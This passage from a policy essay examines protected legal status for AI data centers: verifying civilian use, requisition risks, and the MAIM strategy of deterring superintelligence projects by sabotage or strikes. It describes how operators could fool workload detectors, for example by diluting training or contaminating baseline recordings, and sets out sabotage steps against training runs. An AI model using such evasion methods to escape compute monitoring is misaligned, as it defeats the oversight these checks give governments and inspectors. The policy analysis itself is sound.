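The US military buys much of its AI from companies that also serve the public. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). Biddle described the military's relationship with these four companies as intimate, based on records that The Intercept had sued to obtain (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

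The Pentagon's cloud contracts are growing too. The main one is worth up to $9 billion and covers four large companies. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle*, reported that its successor would be open to other companies. Each new supplier adds data centers that an enemy might suspect of military use.

A dispute with Anthropic showed how deeply one company's models were embedded in Pentagon systems. In February 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from federal contracts because it would not loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In September officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). But in late October Toh and Mullins wrote in *The Pentagon Has a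 Big Tech Problem* (2026) that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement, and they cited reports that the Pentagon was struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems.

Replacing a model can take months because people build other systems around it, but moving the same model to different chips is much quicker. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 100-gigabit link can carry in 80 seconds. A hall that inspectors find free of military work could therefore be doing such work five minutes later.

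These reports show that the American military depends on commercial AI, so a rule that assumed armies would use only their own computers would be unrealistic. None of the reports identifies the buildings where that AI runs.

### Deciding what counts as military work

The example bans military customers rather than military purposes, because inspectors can read a contract more easily than judge what a calculation is for. This rule bars some harmless work, such as scheduling appointments at a military hospital. It also misses some military work, since an officer can ask a chatbot to plan a convoy from an ordinary account, and a company with a billion users cannot keep every soldier out. The ban would have to cover services that a company knowingly sells to the armed forces, but not scattered use through personal accounts.

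Even with perfect compliance, the military would still benefit indirectly. Suppose a government moves the computing work of its banks and universities into protected halls and gives the army the chips they used before. The protected halls run only civilian work, but they have freed thousands of chips for the war. The nearest equivalent under Article 56 is a nuclear station feeding a shared grid, which the ICRC does not regard as direct support. An enemy would probably have to accept this indirect benefit from compute too, since the alternative is to treat every civilian data center as part of the war effort.

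Training raises a bigger problem because companies train general models that both the public and the Pentagon use. If training such a model counts as military work, few leading American training campuses could qualify for protection. If it does not, protected campuses will produce the next generation of models for the army's portal, and an enemy could do nothing about it until copies reached military computers.

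The example draws the line at tuning a model on military data, and Vincent's September report described American officials deploying models tuned for military use. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that states could define limits on military models by the data that goes into them, such as weapons data, but add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military tasks. A defense ministry could therefore take a general model from a protected campus and tune it on a few dozen chips of its own. The rule would keep the tuning off the protected campus without preventing the ministry from obtaining a military model.

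### What site visits can establish

Inspectors in a hall can count the chips, check serial numbers against the register and see how the racks are connected. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of on-site inspection "High", meaning that even a state-linked organization would find it difficult to evade. They based the rating on judgment rather than tests, and it applies to locating chips, not to determining what the chips do.

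People have allegedly tried to fool such visits. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace machines that had already left, and one of the men posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check on arrival that the company's representatives match the names and credentials it submitted beforehand, and to make sure the equipment runs. A government that controls the site, the staff and the roads could stage a more convincing deception.

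Even when the operator is honest, a data hall shows little about who uses it or for what. Users connect remotely, and a rack used to select artillery targets looks the same as one used to check insurance claims.

### What power and current reveal

Electricity use limits how much computing a site can do. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate an upper limit on the hidden computing that a given power record allows, which is much tighter if the inspector can rerun the declared work. This helps inspectors find a large secret job, but military work can be small. Sixteen H100 chips and their share of the cooling use about 24 kilowatts, or 0.05 percent of the power of a 50-megawatt hall. A meter accurate to within 1 percent could miss more than 300 chips. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that small deployments could hide within the margin of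 error of such sensors.

Closer measurements can identify the type of work. Training a model adds a backward pass through the network, which takes twice as much computation as the forward pass that produces an answer. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much energy as running the finished model on it, as Rahman and Tajdari explain in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). Their detector used readings from the chips themselves and identified training with 98 percent accuracy across nine types of chip. Gargiulo and Kulp, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), measured the current flowing into a chip and reached 97 percent accuracy on families of models that were new to their detector.

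Both detectors did worse against operators who tried to hide their training. When the operator disguised a light form of training by diluting it, Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43 percent and Gargiulo and Kulp's fell to between 48 and 88 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a second test, which looks for each update to the model, and their detection rate rose to at least 98 percent.

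Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different method that comes closer to what a protected site would need. He trained a detector only on recordings of the current of an Nvidia H200 chip during permitted work (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle), and the detector then flagged anything that looked different.

The detector caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared work on the test day, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is a good result for one chip running a small model. A 50-megawatt hall has room for about 33,500 chips, so the same rate on every chip would mean roughly 3,800 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine the readings or ignore isolated alarms, and either would make a small hidden job harder to detect.

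The method also depends on the first recordings, which set the alarm threshold. When training made up about 5 percent of them, the detector missed the best-hidden run completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An owner could exploit this by running a military job while inspectors recorded the site's supposedly normal work.

An alarm in Kimpson's system means only that the work differs from what the owner declared. The detector cannot detect whether the user is military. If a defense ministry and an insurance company run the same model on similar images, the current will look much the same, because the two uses differ in what people do with the answers.

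Monitoring a whole building is at an earlier stage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests its method on simulated power records because real ones were not available. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that power records alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

### What network records and chips can report

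An inspector could also monitor the cables connecting a data center to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a short digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out, along with the time. If the inspector later asks, the owner must show that the declared jobs correspond to that traffic. An undeclared job would leave traffic that the owner could not explain. The paper deliberately leaves aside whether a declared job is allowed. A job declared as "image analysis for customer 17" would therefore pass the check whether customer 17 is an insurer or a front for the air force.

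Reading the traffic would reveal more, but most of it is encrypted. The Second Geneva Convention deals with a similar problem by forbidding hospital ships to use secret codes, so that an enemy can check they are not passing on intelligence. A data center that serves banks and hospitals could not work under such a ban.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a secure processor attached to each AI chip that would let others verify claims about the chip's work without seeing the data. Such devices could show which model ran, when, and on how many chips. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated their feasibility "Medium" and expected them to take two to five years.

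Aarne and Petrie consider using reports from the chips themselves to detect military work, but they are doubtful. A chip could not easily detect whether it was controlling a drone at all, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. They also note that an owner could stop the reporting at any moment. The stoppage would at least be noticeable, and the rule could treat it like locking out the inspectors.

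### What customer audits can establish

Customer records give more direct evidence of military use than any sensor does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that billing records are already partly usable for monitoring, because cloud companies keep them to charge customers and detect fraud. Avellar and Grunewald propose two ways to use such records, and both depend on honest paperwork.

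In a line-of-business check, an auditor compares a customer's stated business with company registers and financial statements. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check "Low" because a well-funded organization can set up or buy a company whose business would explain heavy computing use. Their customer checks also include a signed statement that the chips will have no military use, but a front company would sign it.

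A provisioning audit, rated "Medium", adds up how much computing each customer received. The auditor multiplies four numbers:

*total operations = peak operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds × number of chips*

If one customer uses 6,700 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, at 40 percent of capacity for 30 days, the total is about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is seven times the limit on a single training run in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, so it would deserve investigation. But the total would be the same whether the customer was a drug company or a defense ministry.

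A customer can also split its work among several cloud companies so that no single bill looks unusual. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want the companies to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. In their scheme, the cloud company has at least some reason to cooperate with the government, but at a protected site in wartime, both might want to hide a military customer.

Whistleblowers could help more here than with technical violations, since people who negotiate a military contract or support its users know who the customer is. But there may be only a few such people, and they may support the war.

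### The size of a training run and the use of a model

Checking that a site has not trained a very large model is easier than checking who benefits from the models it runs. A large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks. Inspectors can subtract the work they have confirmed from what the chips could have done in that time, and see whether the remainder is enough for a forbidden run. They can tolerate small errors because a forbidden run would be large.

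Another safeguard is to restrict the wiring between chips, though this limits large training runs rather than military use. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Such a group can answer users' questions efficiently but cannot easily join a large training run. However, 128 chips may be enough to select targets, and the slow connections between groups would not prevent that.

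To find out who benefits, someone has to inspect the model's prompts and answers. Scher and Thiergart describe one way to do this without exposing everything. One country writes a filter, the other runs it on all prompts and answers, and the filter outputs only "permitted" or "not permitted". An isolated international committee could examine suspicious cases. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the filter would take one to two years to develop and add less than 10 percent to the cost of running the model. The filter could miss many violations and still be useful, since an army would send thousands of requests and one confirmed case would be enough.

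The filter works best with simple rules. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a ban on all cybersecurity content, which is easier to enforce than a ban on content used for attacks. The equivalent here would be a ban on any mention of weapons, which would block historians and journalists. It would also miss a request to find every truck in a set of photographs, which an army and a highway agency might word identically. The data center would also have to make sure every request passed through the filter, including requests from customers who rent chips and run their own software.

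The example rule could therefore give an enemy fairly good evidence that a site is not training a huge secret model, but much weaker evidence that it is not helping an army.

### Signs and the digital emblem

A sign on the roof can prevent some mistakes by pilots, artillery spotters and drone operators who can see the building. The list of building outlines matters more, because a sign cannot stop a long-range drone that flies to coordinates its crew entered hours earlier. The orange circles that mark dams and reactors would be the wrong symbol, because they warn of dangerous forces that a data center does not contain.

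A facility would need a different kind of mark to show hackers that it is protected. The ICRC is developing a "digital emblem", a machine-readable marker that would identify protected systems on computer networks, as a red cross on the roof identifies a hospital. Cryptography would protect it against forgery. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, chartered a working group on the idea in July 2025, and that a prototype deployment was announced in July 2026.

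The emblem is meant for hospitals, some humanitarian organizations and others who already have legal protection. It shows that protection but does not create it, so states would first have to agree on a protected status for compute. Hickey and colleagues also doubt that the emblem would solve the problem of shared infrastructure. In a cloud, the same servers and network addresses can pass from a hospital to another customer within minutes, so a mark on the hardware could then cover the wrong customer.

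A digital mark can expire, which is an advantage over a painted one. In the example rule, inspectors would issue a certificate on each day that they had full access to a building and found no forbidden customers. If the government expelled them, the certificate would lapse the next day, and nobody would have to remove a mark from the roof. The certificate would be only as reliable as the inspections, and nobody has proposed using the ICRC's digital emblem this way.

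### Hiding behind the sign

An army would gain a good deal by running its targeting model in a data center that the enemy has promised not to hit. Its soldiers could do this from hundreds of kilometers away, so they would not need to bring the vehicles and radios that an observer can photograph when soldiers misuse a hospital.

Existing law does not adequately cover the military use of a protected data center. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which includes pretending to have protected status in order to betray the enemy's trust. But if a model running in the data center helped plan a strike, the victims' trust in the protective sign would not have caused their deaths. A prosecutor could argue that the strike depended on the deception, but the connection is weak. The rule would need to make knowingly using a protected site for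 military work a separate offense, as the 1999 protocol on cultural property does for monuments.

Criminal liability should cover the officials who order the misuse and the managers who certify that no military work is taking place. It should not cover a technician who cannot see what a customer is running. Otherwise the people best placed to report a violation would be afraid to admit they had worked on it.

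The enemy could also abuse the system by accusing one site after another to learn from the inspectors' replies where the military work was. To limit this, inspectors would say only whether the accused building had broken the rule, and would not identify the customer.

### Defending a protected site

A protected campus with no air defenses would depend entirely on the enemy's restraint, and a state or armed group that had never accepted the rule could disable it with a few drones. Powerful air defenses, however, would make the campus a useful military position. The example therefore follows Article 56 in allowing only weapons that can do little except repel an attack on the site, such as guns, jammers and short-range interceptors.

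The radar for the site's air defense guns is also a problem. If it sends its data to the national air defense network, the campus helps protect the whole region, including its army bases. If it has no connection to the network, the gun crews may get very little warning. A Shahed drone flies at about 180 kilometers per hour, so the crew of a gun with a range of 2 kilometers has about 40 seconds to hit it. A one-way link could solve this by letting the site receive warnings without sending anything back. Inspectors could check that the link works in only one direction.

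### Warning, loss and restoration

The example uses two deadlines because some breaches are more urgent than others. Five days, as in the draft agreement on hospital zones, is reasonable for a missing record or a military payroll system, but far too long when a model is choosing targets. If the model finds 40 targets a day, the enemy would have to accept another 200 before acting, which no army is likely to do, and even a 24-hour wait may be hard to accept.

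A warning disadvantages the attacker less than it would with a mobile target, because the building cannot move. The army can move its work, but then the warning has succeeded. If the work goes to an unprotected data center, the enemy may be able to attack it there under the ordinary rules. If it goes to another protected hall, the original warning would still apply, so the army could not gain another 24 hours with each move.

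The rule must also specify who decides whether the accusation is true. If the attacker decides alone, a vague reference to "military and intelligence activities" could end the protection. If the inspectors must always confirm the accusation, the host can block an attack by keeping them out. The example lets an attack go ahead if the inspectors confirm the breach, or if the host refuses to let them into the building before the deadline. If fighting makes the roads impassable, that would not count as a refusal, since the attacker could otherwise end the protection by shelling the roads.

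A building that lost its special protection would still have the ordinary protection of the law. The 30-day wait before special protection is restored discourages an army from using the building at night and claiming that protection again the next morning. States might want a longer wait after a second breach.

A facility could also lose protection if it hosts a training run that breaks limits on AI development, but that rule would serve deterrence rather than the conduct of an existing war.

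### Three versions of the example campus

On the campus described earlier, a defense ministry rents 10 megawatts in the third of four 50-megawatt halls. The table shows how Article 56's test of "regular, significant and direct support" applies to three versions of that campus.

| What the ministry does | Regular | Significant | Direct | Third hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans supply routes two days a month | Probably not | Probably not | Arguable | Stays protected |
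| Selects targets every day | Yes | Yes, if forces rely on it | Yes | Can lose protection |
| Rents nothing, but the state may requisition the hall | No | No | No | Stays protected for now |

**Occasional logistics.** Under the ordinary targeting test, planning supply routes could make the hall a military objective, at least while the work is running. The Article 56 standard would keep it protected, because two days a month is hardly continuous or frequent. That result is harder to accept if the two days fall just before an offensive, when the plan might be significant and direct support. A single use would still not be regular, so the enemy could not attack the hall. Under the example rule, the ministry would also have broken the ban on military customers, and the hall would lose its special status if the ministry did not leave within five days.

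**Daily target selection** is legally the easiest case, because the model's output is more closely linked to an attack than a reactor's electricity is to a radar. But the attacker must still consider other ways to stop the support. Hacking the ministry's servers to disable them, or cutting a cable that only the ministry uses, would spare the other 40 megawatts. Destroying the campus substation would not be a lesser measure, since it would also shut down three halls that play no part in target selection.

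The case is harder if the ministry uses its chips to train a targeting model that it will later run on its own computers. On the ICRC's reading of Article 56, making weapons is not direct support for military operations. Training a model resembles making a weapon, so the hall would stay protected under that standard until the finished model had left. The drafters' report from the 1970s treated arms production as direct support, which would lead to the opposite result. A rule for compute would have to say whether training such a model counts as direct support, because training is one of the main things these sites do.

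**An option to requisition.** A hall that the state could requisition but hasn't gives the armed forces nothing today, so it passes the test. Under the ordinary rules, an enemy could argue that the hall's intended future use makes it a target. A legal power to take over the hall is weak evidence that the state intends to do so, although the power alone might satisfy the American manual's phrase "possible use". An agreed plan naming the hall and the army unit that would move in would be much stronger evidence of intention.

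### Requisition in wartime

Governments often take over civilian property in wartime. In 1982 Britain requisitioned the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor* to carry helicopters and supplies to the Falkland Islands, and Argentine missiles destroyed it. Converting the ship took days of dockyard work, but a data center may need only new passwords and a copy of the army's software to be converted for military use.

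China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for an AI agreement, both have laws for directing civilian resources to defense. China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 obliges organizations and individuals to accept the requisition of civilian resources. The United States has used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies fill defense orders before civilian ones, which can have much the same effect as requisition without a change of ownership. Hickey and colleagues warn technology companies that a host government may requisition their facilities for emergency use or restrict access to them during hostilities. Such restrictions would also keep out inspectors when an enemy most needed their reports.

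Companies may have little power to object. Hickey and colleagues note that some American government contracts require a supplier to keep performing "mission-essential functions" in a crisis. An investment treaty might entitle a foreign owner to compensation, but many treaties make exceptions for national security. Compensation years later also would not restore the site's protection.

The example rule therefore requires a state to give up its right to requisition a listed site, and to write this into its own law before the site joins the list. It could still requisition every other data center in the country. To requisition a listed site, it would first have to give public notice, say 30 days in advance, that it was removing the site from the list. The site would lose its protection when the notice period ended.

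An enemy would have reason to doubt this promise. A government that was losing a war and had 200 megawatts of idle AI chips within reach would be under great pressure to use them, and a wartime legislature can repeal a law quickly. Resident inspectors could report the takeover, but only after it had begun. The enemy might therefore be tempted to strike before the government took the chips.

States could reduce that temptation by making the conversion slower. A secure processor of the kind Aarne and Petrie describe could require two keys before the chips accept new software, and inspectors could hold one of them. An army that seized the hall would have to defeat this lock or replace the hardware. The lock would have to resist a national government that physically held the chips, and Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips were secure enough. The lock would also let outsiders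 block a country's civilian computing, so a state that did not fully trust the inspectors would probably refuse to install it.

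## Deterrence that depends on being able to strike

The best-known plan for deterring a race to superintelligence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on rivals being able to attack each other's data centers. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Immunity for declared data centers would remove the threat that MAIM depends on.

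### How the threat would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that built such AI might lose control of it and endanger everyone, or, if no other country had it, might develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. Rivals would fear for their survival in either case, so the paper predicts that they would disable the project before it succeeded. A government that expects this has less reason to start. In the paper's view, the leading AI powers are already in this position, without any treaty.

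The attacks would escalate in five steps:

- **Espionage.** Spies read developers' messages and find out what a project is doing.
- **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly.
- **Overt cyberattacks.** Hackers delete code or shut down a data center's cooling or power supply.
- **Physical attacks.** Missiles or other weapons hit data centers or the power plants that feed them. The paper considers this step probably unnecessary.
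- **Broader hostilities.** The attacker strikes many data centers or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

The paper's main example of a project worth stopping is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and build their successors.

MAIM works only while data centers remain vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses, because a country that could stop incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first. The paper recommends similar understandings against fortifying data centers. It says few states are likely to fortify them anyway, since an underground site could take three to five times as long to build and push a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It also advises building data centers far from cities, in case rivals attack them.

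### Exposed to attack or safe from it

MAIM and protected status would both keep large data centers above ground and open to inspection, but they give owners opposite reasons to accept this. Under protected status, a government admits inspectors in return for its rivals' promise not to attack. Under MAIM, rivals use the threat of attack as leverage to demand inspections, and they would lose that leverage if they made such a promise.

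In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr says the United States and China could formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. This is the closest any of the main participants in the debate comes to proposing immunity. But he would also have the United States hide, disperse, harden and defend parts of its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts resilience ahead of threats.

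| | Rivals threaten to attack | Rivals promise not to attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Data centers visible and vulnerable** | MAIM | Protected status |
| **Data centers dispersed or hardened** | Unrestrained race | Mazarr's proposal |

Mazarr's approach is safer if the promise fails, because the owner does not rely entirely on that promise. But protected status better suits an agreement that limits training, because it keeps the sites few and visible.

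### Detection and thresholds

MAIM requires governments to know how close their rivals are to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways they could get this wrong. A government might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for dominance, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and respond too late. Counting chips does not solve the problem, because better algorithms can bring large gains with little new hardware. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheaply trained R1 model in January 2025. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also expresses doubt that great powers would recognize the critical threshold in time.

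*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff also wrote the draft agreement, adds that even developers cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. A foreign spy would know less. A state could also advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. The demand for inspections is circular, because rivals are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening whoever crosses the threshold, but they would need inspections to see that someone had crossed it.

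Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of an intelligence recursion and superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that a threshold doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat. They believe poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

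A vague threat can make a government cautious, but this defense of ambiguity does not apply to protected status. If the exceptions to a facility's immunity are vague, an attacker can claim that the immunity has ended. A rule for declared compute would need a threshold that inspectors can measure, such as the draft agreement's cap on training runs. The cap is a crude measure of danger because algorithms improve, but two hostile governments could at least agree on what it means.

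### Whether sabotage can stop a project

MIRI expects sabotage mostly to cause delays. Engineers watch training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's critique describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

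Critics at RAND doubt the threat for other reasons. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state loses its AI program whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers the attack. It therefore has little reason to give in.

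Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even against a determined rival. The rival would have to protect its data centers with money it could otherwise spend on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is more modest than the original claim that projects would end before completion.

A more basic doubt is whether any country could get far enough ahead to justify such attacks. Wildeford writes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States and China are probably only months apart. But Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

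The attacks of 2026 offer some evidence, although none of the attackers was enforcing limits on AI. Analysts quoted in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) linked Iran's attacks, the first of the year, to AI's growing strategic role. Kutuzov, writing for the business site Oninvest, noted that they came almost exactly a year after *Superintelligence Strategy* played down physical strikes. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex's supercomputers show that physical attacks can interrupt AI work when the targets are few and within range, but American and Chinese campuses are more numerous and an ocean apart.

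The effects on the victims were less encouraging for MAIM. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman 2026) argues that Iran wanted to create hesitation about the UAE's AI plans and failed. Yandex responded by making its equipment harder to find, but both MAIM and an inspection agreement need equipment to be easy to find.

### Dispersal and escalation

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence has benefits but could break down in two ways. If training methods become efficient enough, developers may no longer need large data centers, leaving rivals without an obvious target. If developers learn to stop hackers and saboteurs, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable.

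Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other obsessively and may start a war over a misreading. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. However, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another RAND study, considers a preventive attack much less likely than *Superintelligence Strategy* does.

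Hendrycks and Khoja reject the charge that MAIM is coercive. They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, that others could consider its pursuit of dominance an act of war, and that sabotage is a form of self-defense. Their argument is partly moral and partly legal, but the legal part is weak.

### The ban on threats and preventive force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits both the threat and the use of force. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a threat is illegal if carrying it out would be illegal. A government that threatens to bomb a rival's data center therefore needs a legal basis for the bombing.

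Article 51 allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many states also accept that a country may act first when an attack is imminent. The traditional standard comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state insisted that the need to act be instant and overwhelming, leaving no time for deliberation.

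A preventive strike against a threat that has not yet developed goes well beyond that standard. In its 2002 security strategy, the United States claimed a broad right to act early, but most states reject that claim. A United Nations panel advised in 2004 that governments fearing a more distant threat should take their case to the Security Council.

Training a model is not an armed attack, and the developer may be a company with no plans to attack anyone. A rival state would have a better case for striking in self-defense if it had solid evidence that the developer's government meant to use the finished AI to disable the rival's nuclear forces within days. But by then it might be too late for MAIM to work.

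Nuclear deterrence is on firmer legal ground than MAIM in this respect, because it threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that under MAIM, rivals would act before any attack. This difference answers critics who say MAIM lacks a reliable means of retaliation, but it also removes the usual justification for using force.

Governments have more freedom with measures short of force. A state that suffers a breach of international law may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, meant to make the other side comply. They must be proportionate and, where possible, reversible, and they may not involve force. Mild cyber sabotage might qualify if the target state had broken a treaty on AI training. Without such a treaty, training a powerful model breaks no rule, so rivals would have no grounds for countermeasures.

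### The first missile and the first line of code

Even a single strike starts an armed conflict, so a country that fired a missile at a data center in peacetime would have to show that the building was a military objective.

Fear of a rival's superweapons might satisfy that test if the rival's armed forces intended to use the model, but fear that the rival will lose control of its AI would not. A reckless civilian experiment, however dangerous, contributes nothing to the enemy's military action. One of the two main reasons for MAIM therefore does not justify classifying the data center as a target.

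Sabotage is harder to classify, because an "attack" has to be an act of violence. The Tallinn Manual treats a cyber operation as an attack if the attacker can reasonably expect it to injure people or damage objects. Most of the manual's experts also included operations that stop a system from working until someone replaces physical parts. The ICRC goes further and counts disabling a computer as an attack, while Israel requires physical damage.

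Hackers who make chips overheat and fail have damaged objects on any of these views. If they corrupt a training run instead, the chips still work, but the owner loses months of work and a great deal of electricity. Israel would not call this an attack, and it is unclear whether it would be one under the ICRC's approach.

| Step | Use of force under the Charter? | "Attack" under the law of armed conflict? |
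|---|---|---|
| Reading a developer's messages | No | No |
| Corrupting a training run | Probably not | Disputed |
| Making chips burn out | Probably | Yes |
| Switching off a cooling system | Depends on the damage | Yes if it causes damage, otherwise disputed |
| Firing a missile at a data center | Yes | Yes |

The law of armed conflict may not apply to covert sabotage in peacetime, because corrupting a training run might not start an armed conflict. If so, a rule that protected data centers only in war would not cover most of MAIM's early steps. The agreement between India and Pakistan avoids this gap by applying in both peace and war.

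### The draft agreement's enforcement article

Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow "Protective Actions" against any state or group that is trying, or about to try, to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions include hacking, seizing chips and using military force to destroy AI hardware. Abecassis, one of the draft's authors, describes the coalition behind it as a defensive military alliance of former rivals.

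The article sets several limits:

- The state that acts must have credible evidence, and its action must be necessary and proportionate.
- Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.
- It must publish a statement that explains its purpose, names the targets and says what would end the action.
- It may not annex territory or use the action to change a government.
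- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended.

Other parties promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, reviews each action afterward. An earlier version, *Article XII* on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also required the council to report its review to a conference of all the parties. The later draft omits this requirement.

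Scher and colleagues base the article on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the Charter, and argue that states may have to act early because the danger could develop quickly. This argument faces the same objection as MAIM. A stronger basis is consent, since each party would have agreed in advance that others could act against it. But the Charter prevails over other treaties, and lawyers disagree about how far a state can sign away its protection from force. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, it accepted a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey take action to preserve its constitutional order. Turkey relied on that treaty when it invaded in 1974, and Turkish troops are still there.

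The article also covers states that never joined, and consent does not justify attacks on them. It covers states that leave as well. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large chip clusters from its territory or make them permanently inoperable.

The draft requires attackers to minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The proportionality rule has no exception for mission requirements, and the parties could not change it among themselves.

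The article allows attacks only where there is evidence of a violation, but it contains no promise that declared data centers are safe. Adding one would be a small change to the text, and it would mean much more if the parties also stopped letting each government judge the evidence for itself.

### Three ways to combine immunity with enforcement

A declared site could keep its immunity until an agreed body found that it had hosted a banned training run. This rule would protect honest governments from attack while keeping MAIM's threat of a strike against those that cheat.

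But a civilian site would keep its ordinary protection, and in peacetime the Charter would still prohibit bombing it. The treaty would therefore need something like the draft's advance consent, or the parties would have to go to the Security Council.

Governments could promise not to bomb declared data centers while staying free to spy on them and hack them. That would keep the first steps of MAIM and rule out the steps most likely to start a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends that states improve their cyberattacks so they can avoid physical ones.

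The parties would have to decide whether to define the ban by the weapon used or the damage done, since a cyberattack can also destroy chips. They would have to keep hackers away from the inspectors' instruments, or nobody could trust the readings. If developers learned to keep hackers out, rivals could stop a banned training run only by breaking their promise not to use missiles.

Inspectors could switch off the chips instead of leaving rivals to destroy them. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions "joint off-switches", and Scher and colleagues list three versions for states worried that a partner might withdraw. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently disable the other's clusters. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licenses. Or states could put important data centers in third countries,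 which could confiscate the equipment.

An off switch that either rival can use alone is close to a weapon. In a crisis over Taiwan, each government would be tempted to disable the other's AI first. Expiring licenses are safer if neutral inspectors control the renewals and a lapse only pauses the chips. If a government expelled the inspectors, its chips would still stop when the license ran out, unless its engineers could defeat the lock.

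### What cheating would cost

Suppose a government is considering using a declared 300-megawatt campus for a banned training run that it values at $2 billion. The campus holds 200,000 chips, worth about $6 billion at 2025 prices.

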